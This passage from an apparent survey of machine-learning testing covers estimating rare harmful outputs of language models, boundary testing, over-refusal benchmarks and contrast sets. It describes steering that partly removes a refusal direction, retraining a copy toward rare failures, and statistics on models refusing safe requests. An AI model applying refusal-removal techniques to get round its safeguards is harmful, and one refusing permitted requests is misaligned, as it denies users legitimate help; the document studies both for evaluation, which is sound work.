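| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column if even one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so the figures mean that for many requests the probability of harm is small but not zero, not that these models usually comply. The models' relative safety can also depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on one answer but are ten percentage points apart after 10,000.

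Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues built proposals by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal values while it writes. They compared the average values on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly removed that direction. The steered model refuses less often, but the weights of its answers are hard to control because each weight is the product of the ratios for all the answer's tokens. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.05, the weight is already about 130. One remedy is to let the steered model write only the opening and the original model write the rest, because every token from the original model has a ratio of 1.

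Angell and colleagues used this method to match the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. This comparison is least reliable for the rarest failures, where the method is most needed. Ten harmful answers among 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers.

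Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to make a rare event more likely, without needing any examples of the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program adjusts the penalty's strength according to how uneven the importance weights become. This is meant to limit *under-coverage*, their term for the problem seen in the French failures above. They tested the method on events whose probabilities they could establish independently.

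The experiments covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. The estimates are still coarse. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, which is enough precision to tell one in a million from one in 100 million. It is harder to establish whether the method works as well for complicated failures, such as an agent deleting important data, because nobody has reference probabilities for them.

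A proposal is also specific to one definition of failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this by sampling only from the original model. Their program starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then gives each group the same number of continuations without changing the group's total weight.

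Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers have a weight of 0.001 each, and ten of them look dangerous. The program makes 500 copies from those ten and divides their total weight of 0.01 equally among the copies, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If five of the copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. Without the copying, those ten answers would have produced a failure in only about one run in ten.

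The estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, but bad groups make it vary more between runs. On a task with a small story-writing model and a failure probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best groupings were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while random grouping was about a fifth as efficient. Even with the best grouping, estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself. Liu and colleagues also ran the steering method of Angell and colleagues on this task. Its estimates varied more than would be expected from plain sampling with the same budget, so the 10- to 20-fold saving evidently does not carry over to every task.

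The weighted-ensemble method showed its clearest advantage when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling. On another story prompt, two proposal-based methods underestimated the probability of the wider category by about 60%, because their proposals had concentrated on the original one. Weighted-ensemble runs that grouped answers partly by the model's internal values were within about 2%. This matters because developers revise their definitions of harm as they discover new kinds.

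*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) addresses the coverage problem by computing only a lower bound on the probability of harm. The method searches for likely routes to harmful answers and calculates the bound with the same kind of confidence interval as in the earlier example of 18 correct cases out of 20. If the search misses some failures, the bound is still valid but falls further below the true probability. The method can therefore show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

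### Forecasting from a small test to wide use

A risk estimate for one query may not apply to another, even a paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate went from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the riskiest paraphrase. The lower figure is far too small for them to check, but plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers.

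Much of the risk in use therefore comes from the worst queries, including some that no tester has tried. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, can be used to extrapolate to them, much as hydrologists use a shorter record to estimate the height of a flood expected once in 1,000 years. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). They assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the theory predicts for extremes, behaves this way. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

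The assumption means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the last two are forecasts:

| Queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
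| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly with Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, which is the dangerous kind of error because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it in 72%, presumably because ordinary low-risk queries dominate the fit.

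Risk can also add up even when no single query is especially risky. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

All of these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues say that they did not test what happens when the kinds of query change, and that real attackers may adapt to the model. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the number of test queries, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a step of six. Angell and colleagues successfully predicted the worst risk among unseen queries from their own estimates, but this was an easy case because they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request would usually have been in both the seen and unseen sets.

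*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often ten open-weight and two frontier models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between distributions of prompts. A failure probability for a language model therefore means little unless the tester also reports the distribution of prompts used to estimate it.

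### When the judge is wrong

These estimates also need a test oracle to decide which outputs count as failures. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided needing one by computing the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities. This calculation is exact and takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording that gives the same information. In a smaller test, they instead sampled answers and searched them for keywords, and the forecasts remained accurate.

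Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Even very rare mistakes matter when the failures being measured are this rare. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 answers per request, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge was more accurate than that. Only 17.9% of requests to that model led to a flagged answer, so a constant false-alarm rate could not have been much above 1 in 50,000. But the rate could be higher for another model whose refusals look different.

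False alarms distort the estimate more than missed failures do. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers halves the estimate, which is a small error on a scale of powers of ten. But if the true rate is one in 10 million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, then 99% of the flagged answers in a plain sample are false alarms and the estimate is about 100 times too high. People can check for this by reading the flagged answers. With importance sampling, they should start with the answers that have the largest weights, because a few of them can make up most of the estimate.

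## How is a model tested near its decision boundary?

Testing near the boundary means finding inputs at which the model's answer changes and then checking whether the correct answer changes there too. In the loan example, the model approves applicants from an income of 40 but the policy requires 42, so the approvals between those incomes are wrong. If the policy also started at 40, an applicant earning 40.1 would still have a tiny margin, but approving them would be correct.

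A model can therefore classify an input correctly even when the margin is small. The inputs it misclassifies lie between its boundary and the correct one. Where those boundaries are far apart, a misclassified input can be far from the model's boundary, as the pensioner with large savings was.

### Margin and bisection

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Its margin has an exact formula:

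margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Here w is the list of weights, x is the input, b is a constant and ‖w‖ is the length of w, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (4, 2), w · x + b = 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 − 10 = 10 and ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 10 / 5 = 2. The nearest point on the boundary is (2.8, 0.4).

An input's margin, or distance from the decision boundary, depends on how the tester measures distance. The loan applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 10 has a margin of 5 if only income can change. If debt can change too, the margin is 5/√5, or about 2.24, because an applicant with an income of 44 and a debt of 12 is on the boundary. Recording debt in hundreds of euros instead of thousands raises this margin to 4.9, although the applicant and the model are the same.

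Neural networks have no such formula, and an exact calculation is infeasible for large ones, so testers search for the boundary. The simplest method, bisection, starts with two inputs that get different answers, tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still get different answers, and repeats. Twenty halvings shrink the segment to about a millionth of its length. If a model refuses an income of €30,000 and approves one of €50,000, this locates the income at which the decision changes to within two cents.

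Bisection finds a crossing on the chosen path, which may not be the nearest one. In the linear example, a search from (4, 2) towards (0, 0) reaches the boundary at a distance of 2.24, and a search towards (0, 2) reaches it at 3.33. Each distance is only an upper limit on the true margin, which is 2. A guaranteed lower limit, called a certified radius, requires a proof. If the path crosses the boundary three times, bisection reports only one of the crossings. If the path runs between two photographs, the crossing may be at a meaningless blend of the two.

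### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, avoid such images by changing a description of the input instead of its pixels. Their tool, DeepJanus, turns a handwritten digit into a set of curves, moves the points that control the curves, and redraws the digit. For driving, it moves the control points of a two-lane road, and a neural network then steers a simulated car along the road.

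DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs in which the system handles only one correctly. It builds each starting pair from an input that the system handles correctly and a slightly altered copy. It then improves the pairs by evolutionary search, making random changes and keeping the pairs that do best on two scores.

One DeepJanus score measures how close a pair of inputs is to the boundary by multiplying two numbers, one for each member. A member's number is positive if the system behaves correctly on it and negative if the system fails. For a digit, the number is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. For a road, it is half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. If the members' numbers are 0.30 and 0.10, the product is 0.03. If a change then lowers the second number to −0.05, the product becomes negative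 because the members are now on opposite sides of the boundary.

The other score is higher for pairs whose two members are similar to each other but different from the pairs already found. Without this, early versions of the search kept returning to one small part of the boundary.

Riccio and Tonella tested a good and a poor version of both a digit classifier and a driving network. The digit classifiers had accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%. The good driving network was trained on 30 varied roads and the poor one on a single wavy road. DeepJanus found 229 roads on which the poorly trained car left its lane, and 56 of them met US design guidelines for how sharply a road may bend. For the well-trained car, only 1 of 142 did, and it met the limit by less than half a foot. Unlike the good driving network, the good digit classifier failed mostly on valid inputs. People could still read 69 of the 90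 digits it got wrong, compared with 82 of 90 for the poor classifier.

Riccio and Tonella also summarise each set of pairs by its *radius*, the average distance from a standard input such as a straight road or a digit in a handwriting-style font. A larger radius should mean the system tolerates larger changes. For the failing digits, the radius was 10.60 for the good classifier and 10.33 for the poor one. That difference is statistically significant but less than 3%, although the poor classifier makes almost 18 times as many errors on ordinary test data. For the failing roads, the difference (57.2 against 55.6) was not significant. The radius also depends on the distance measure, a choice they call crucial. The count of valid roads is much more informative.

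Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, an earlier tool that alters pixels directly. The radius of DLFuzz's images was nearly the same for the good classifier (9.89) and the poor one (9.98), so it could not be used to distinguish them. Riccio and Tonella treat DeepJanus's larger radius as evidence of more thorough exploration. This is debatable, because a tester who wants the nearest error would prefer a smaller radius. DeepJanus has clearer advantages in realism and scope. Its digits look like handwriting, while DLFuzz's look like noisy copies, and DLFuzz can't test a moving car because it alters one still image at a time.

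### Aiming at a particular class

Curves can describe a digit, but nobody has a comparable description for everyday photographs. Generative models avoid the need for one by learning from examples to produce new images. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) notes that they may also produce inputs that small alterations to existing images cannot. Sinvad, one of the earlier tools of this kind, uses a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent vector, and rebuilds an image from that list. Sinvad changes and recombines latent vectors at random and keeps those that produce images closer to the boundary.

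Mimicry, a tool built by Weißl and colleagues, targets a particular class, unlike DeepJanus and Sinvad. For example, it generates an image that the classifier classifies as a 5 and finds the second most probable class, which might be 6. It then generates a 6 and blends the latent vectors of the two images. The generator has separate layers for overall shape, texture and colour, and Mimicry gives each layer its own blending weight, so it can alter an object's shape while keeping its colours. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the two classes are about equally probable. If a third class comes closer during the search, Mimicry can target that class instead.

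A search can also drift away from the boundary it was first approaching. Weißl and colleagues measure this with the *escape ratio*, the share of final images for which the classifier no longer ranks the original class among the two most probable. Each tool could run the classifier up to 15,000 times per image.

| Images | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 1% | 2% |
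| House numbers | 1% | 23% | 28% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0% | 30% | not applicable |
| Larger photographs (ten ImageNet classes) | 7% | 59% | not applicable |

Mimicry is slow, taking almost seven minutes for 15,000 steps on the larger photographs, compared with eight seconds for Sinvad. People saw either of the two intended classes in only 25% of the images Mimicry produced there, compared with 31% for Sinvad. The classifier was evenly split between two classes while most viewers saw neither, so these images are of little help in locating the correct boundary.

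*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies one possible control, truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards their average. Truncation usually makes generated images more typical but less varied. This trade-off is awkward for boundary testing because the unusual images may be the ones the model gets wrong.

### Choosing inputs by the model's uncertainty

A tester with a large pool of unlabelled inputs may not need to generate any. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, rank existing inputs by how undecided the model is, so that people can label the most doubtful ones first. The score uses only the model's output probabilities:

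score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's class probabilities would differ. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. With three classes, probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.64.

Feng and colleagues graded each ranking from 0 (all errors at the end) to 1 (all errors at the front). On a small digit classifier, DeepGini reached 0.984. Rankings based on neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network's internal activity a test triggers, scored between 0.02 and 0.66.

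DeepGini can't find confident errors. An input with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 0.04 whether the answer is right or wrong, so DeepGini ranks it near the bottom. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show the possible effect in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, where they graded rankings on a scale on which a random order scores 50. For a classifier of house numbers, DeepGini's ranking scored 88.7 on ordinary images but 50.3 on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial images, about the same as a random order.

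The proposed remedy combines two scores. One compares the predicted class with the strongest alternative, and the other measures how sparse the predicted class's training examples are near the input in the model's internal representation. The combination scored 90.9 on the ordinary images and 65.8 on the mixture. The 65.8 is better than it looks because the highest possible score is 100 minus half the error rate, or 75 if half the inputs are misclassified. One of the old neuron-coverage rankings scored higher on the mixture, at 69.4, but as low as 25 on other data.

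The margin may also help detect errors a model makes confidently. *RAT* (2025) compares ways of detecting wrong predictions and reports that all of them get worse when the model is confident. The robust radius, an estimate of how far an input can change before the model's answer changes, worsened the least.

Uncertainty-based selection is also unsuitable for estimating accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 selection methods. For one digit classifier, accuracy on the inputs that DeepGini chose differed from the true accuracy by 52 percentage points, compared with 0.75 points for random selection. The weights used in active testing can't correct this error, because a fixed ranking gives most of the pool no chance of selection.

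A method that finds more errors may not find more kinds of error. On one film-review classifier, DeepGini found an average of 68.5 errors, while random selection found about 21. When Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors, DeepGini's errors formed two groups and the randomly selected ones formed four.

The two 2026 studies got different results for surprise scores, which measure how far an input lies from the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the distance-based version exposed more errors than DeepGini in almost every setting where they could use both. Li and colleagues found it barely better than chance, but they ordered inputs to cover the whole range of surprise values instead of starting with the most surprising, which probably explains much of the difference.

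### Why errors lie so close to ordinary inputs

Searches often find a misclassified image very close to one that the model classifies correctly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect this from a model that sometimes fails on randomly corrupted images.

Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise to an image, meaning an independent, normally distributed random amount with standard deviation σ for each number in the image. For a linear model, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The model fails when this part exceeds the margin d. If μ is the failure rate and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below t, then μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to

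d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, from the original. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise rarely reaches it because the noise spreads over 3,072 directions and very little of it is towards the boundary.

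The formula also shows that the margin grows slowly as a model improves. If the failure rate in the same noise drops by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error only roughly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.48.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several image classifiers and compared the distances with the formula's predictions. Most distances were close to those it predicted. One classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away from the photograph, and a search found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was about 31 away. A search that accepted any wrong class found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the classifier labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The formula gives the rough scale of the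 distance but can be wrong by a factor of ten for a single image. One exception among the models was a digit classifier trained on adversarial images, which resisted small changes better but did no better in noise.

A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model fails on a share μ of the noisy copies, where μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps errors farthest away. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, not the clean original, but it shows that a nearby error doesn't imply a strangely shaped boundary. To push errors far away in every direction, a developer would have to reduce failures in heavy noise almost to zero.

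### The line between answering and refusing

Language models trained to answer ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones have a boundary between answering and refusing. Testers write prompts that lie close to this boundary on either side, since bisection needs a midpoint and two sentences don't have one. For example, they could pair a question about blowing up a balloon with one about blowing up a bridge. Such pairs resemble a contrast set, in which small edits change the correct answer.

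*XSTest* (2023) is the best-known collection of prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. It has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts built on the same sentence patterns. A model can fail by refusing a safe request or by complying with an unsafe one. Several leading models of 2023 often refused safe requests, apparently because they reacted to particular words. When asked how to blow up a balloon, for example, one version of Llama 2 answered that the question was not meaningful.

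Testers need error rates for both safe and unsafe prompts, because a model that refuses everything makes no mistakes on the unsafe ones. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports a separate rate for excessive refusal because a safety score that counts polite refusals as safe can't detect it.

Two studies from 2026 show how the errors trade off on XSTest. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tries to make refusals more psychologically informed through added instructions or further training. *Safe Transformer* (2026) adds an internal switch that classifies each request as safe or unsafe. The last column below is the first rate minus the second, which would be about 0 for a model that refuses at random, however often it refuses, and 100 for one that perfectly separates safe from unsafe prompts.

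| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts not answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsychoSafe: original model | 59.0% | 13.2% | 45.8 |
| PsychoSafe: added instructions | 78.5% | 24.0% | 54.5 |
| PsychoSafe: further training | 17.0% | 3.6% | 13.4 |
| Safe Transformer: original model | 42.0% | 5.2% | 36.8 |
| Safe Transformer: automatic switch | 99.5% | 68% | 31.5 |

The added instructions improved the separation between safe and unsafe prompts somewhat but caused more false refusals. The automatic switch mostly shifted the boundary toward refusal, so the model refused nearly every unsafe prompt but also two thirds of the safe ones. Further training in the PsychoSafe study shifted the boundary toward answering and made the separation much worse. This measure of separation counts false refusals and missed unsafe prompts equally, and a developer who considers one of these errors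 more harmful would give it more weight.

Newer test sets build the pairs more systematically. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces one with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types, and marks the words in each prompt that might trigger a refusal. For some types, it makes the unsafe version by removing or changing whatever made the original safe. A companion set covers conversations of several turns, where earlier messages supply the context. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) draws on two other paired sets, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. From their harmful prompts, it keeps only those that a safety-trained model refuses but the same model answers without that training. These prompts lie between the two models' boundaries, so they show where safety training changed the outcome.

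A false-refusal rate depends heavily on the prompts. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), the same unmodified model fully refused 26.2% of the harmless prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench and 2.9% of those in the English part of MORBench. The OR-Bench prompts were chosen because they tend to provoke refusals, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would be refused. Many answers are also only partial refusals. The same model partly refused another 9.7% of the hard prompts, and a partial answer may still give a user what they need.

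People can disagree about where the correct boundary is. The people who write a test set decide which prompts count as safe, and developers' policies differ, so a refusal that is correct under one policy can be an error under another.

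## Does the model notice an edit that should change its answer?

The loan model wrongly refuses the pensioner with large savings because it gives savings no weight. If a tester cuts the savings to zero, the model still refuses, and the refusal is now correct. The answer should have changed between the two versions but didn't. A tester who tried only the version without savings would have recorded a success.

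A counterfactual edit that changes the correct answer can expose a model that relies on something the edit left unchanged. A language model, for example, may give the usual answer to that kind of question, or recall a fact from its training data instead of using the text it was given. Ordinary test data rarely reveal this, because there these answers are usually correct.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned such edits into a general method for testing language models. Their starting point is that people who write examples for datasets fall into habits. In a well-known task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" often appears when the sentences contradict each other and almost never when one follows from the other. A model can do well by treating "cat"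 as a sign of contradiction, because the test data share this pattern with the training data. DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over Wikipedia passages, has similar patterns. The most common answer to its "how many" questions is 2, and questions about which event came first tend to follow the order of the passage.

Nobody can fill every gap in a dataset, so Gardner and colleagues add inputs close to individual test items. For a test item x, they consider every input x′ within a small distance ε, together with its correct answer y′. A contrast set is any sample of these inputs, usually ones whose correct answer differs from that of x. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original. No distance measure works well for sentences, so experts judge what counts as a small edit.

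The experts list the skills that the dataset should test. They then draw items from the test data, edit each one to target a listed skill, and record the new answer. One item pairs two photographs with a sentence saying that one of them shows two similar chow dogs face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes the sentence false, and so does swapping in a different photograph. In DROP, the experts replaced "shortest" with "longest", or changed the dates in a passage to reverse the order of two events. The rest of the item stays the same, so any misleading cue there still points to the old answer.

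Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits, since they know best what it should measure. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them would take 17 to 50 hours. Edits to grammatical analyses took about 15 minutes each. The experts wrote the edits without looking at any model's answers so that, unlike the pictures in ImageNet-A, the edits would not depend on one model's mistakes. Contrast sets are nearly the reverse of adversarial examples, which change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

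The team built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading or near-leading model of the time on each. All ten models did worse on the edited items. The table gives six of the results in per cent, along with human scores on four of the tests.

| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP: arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
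| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref: who or what does a word refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES: applying a text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| English grammar: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |

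The original and edited scores for DROP and Quoref give partial credit for partly correct answers.

The most revealing result is in grammar, where the model almost never changed its analysis when the end of the sentence changed. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". The model's analysis apparently depended only on the words "demanded talks with". The same kind of model scored 95.7% on the standard test of English grammar.

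These results are for models from 2020, each trained for a single task. They don't show how a current general-purpose language model would do on the same items. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model has the right decision boundary, because contrast sets can only reveal failures.

### Scoring whole sets

Consistency, the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right, is a stricter measure than accuracy. Suppose a model is tested on 100 originals, each with one edited version, and gets 90 originals and 80 edited versions right. Its average accuracy is 85%. If all ten failed originals are paired with failed edits, 20 pairs contain an error and consistency is 80%. If the errors all fall in different pairs, 30 pairs contain an error and consistency is 70%.

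The gap between accuracy and consistency is larger for a model that ignores the edits. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the edit always switches the correct one. A model that gives the same answer to both versions always gets one version right and the other wrong. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero, whereas random guessing would give a consistency of 25%.

By the same reasoning, scores of 93.8% and 84.2% on the film reviews imply a consistency of at least 78.0%. The reported figure is 77.8%, and the small shortfall could arise if the 93.8% also covers reviews outside the contrast sets. Consistency this close to the minimum means that the model almost never got both versions of a review wrong. Since a review is either positive or negative, the model must have given both versions the same verdict in about 22% of the pairs.

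Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, has almost five edited versions per original. The model got 86.1% of the originals and 71.1% of the edited questions right. If its errors were independent, it would get every question right in about 17% of the sets. It did so in 59.0%, so the errors were concentrated in certain sets. A consistency of 59% with five edits per original is a better result than 59% with one, so comparing datasets by consistency alone would be misleading.

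### Whether the edited items are simply harder

A model may score lower on edited items because the new questions are harder or less clearly worded, not because it ignored the edits. To check this, Gardner and colleagues took at least 100 originals and one edited version of each from four datasets and answered them themselves, excluding anyone who had written the edits. On film reviews, people scored 0.4 percentage points lower on the edited versions, and the model scored 9.6 points lower. On ROPES, the drops were 3.0 points for people and 15.2 for the model. Difficulty is therefore mostly ruled out as the explanation for these two datasets. On Quoref, people dropped 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so difficulty may account for much of the model's drop.

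There was no such comparison for DROP, which had the largest fall in score, and some of its edits deliberately added reasoning steps. But added difficulty was probably not the main cause of the fall, because the model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps and only 47.3 on those where the experts had rearranged the events. Rearranging the events makes a question only slightly harder, but it prevents the model from relying on the order of the passage.

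*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its design. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. PhD students edited each one in two ways. A simple edit, usually to a number, changes the answer but not the method of solution. A hard edit also changes little of the text, but the original method no longer works. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, for four of the 18 models tested.

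| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The simple edits changed every answer, and the two strongest models still solved nearly as many problems as before, so they were not just reciting memorised answers. The drop on the hard edits is more difficult to interpret, because Huang and colleagues intended those problems to need better problem-solving. One of their strategies was to raise the degree of a polynomial, which would trouble even a student who read the question carefully.

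They therefore examined the errors. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the model must find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and ten consecutive groups, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third must both sit next to the second. Each consecutive group now counts in only two of its six possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that all three must sit together and answered 1/12, ignoring the order. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

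The team estimated from samples of 20 errors that this sort of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few cases, the true figure for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Still, the result suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop and ordinary difficulty much of the rest. Showing a model the original problem with its solution could also make it do worse on the hard version, which fits the idea that the old method misleads it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors are much stronger at mathematics, so the scores aren't evidence of a current weakness.

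Without an unedited version for comparison, a tester cannot tell whether a model lost marks because it ignored the edit or for some other reason. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 open-ended questions to six models, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A model acting as judge gave the best of them, GPT-5.5, 64.6 out of 100. Some answers drifted from the imagined premise, but the lost marks could also reflect the difficulty of writing a good alternative history or the judge's preferences.

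### Altered pictures of familiar things

Wrong answers are more informative when the tester can predict which wrong answer a habit would produce. For example, a model that answers from memory should say that a five-legged dog has four legs, whereas one that is bad at counting should give various wrong answers.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five vision-language models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which give text answers to questions about pictures. All five answered every question correctly about unaltered pictures of animals, logos, flags and other well-known subjects. The researchers then made changes such as adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo, with similar edits to flags and game boards. Average accuracy across seven kinds of picture was 17%, and about 76% of answers would have been correct for the familiar version.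 Accuracy on animals with an extra leg was 2%.

The 17% average mixes clear cases with hard ones. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures are evidently hard for people too. One of the seven categories consists of optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, on which the models scored 51%, no better than guessing. The animal pictures give cleaner evidence. A simple classifier that read the output of the models' image-processing components could identify the number of legs with 95% accuracy, so the information was in the system even though the models' answers did not reflect it.

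Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, apparently because the background helps a model recognise the subject and so recall the usual number. The share of answers giving the usual number fell by about 41 percentage points, nearly twice the gain in accuracy, so other wrong answers must have replaced many of them. The models therefore also had some trouble counting, which had been hidden by their habit of giving the usual number.

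In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) designed their test to separate these two problems. They used an image generator to make an ordinary picture, such as one of a rabbit, and then had it change the number of one body part or component while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. People checked all 554 pairs. Most of the numbers are small, so counting itself should be easy.

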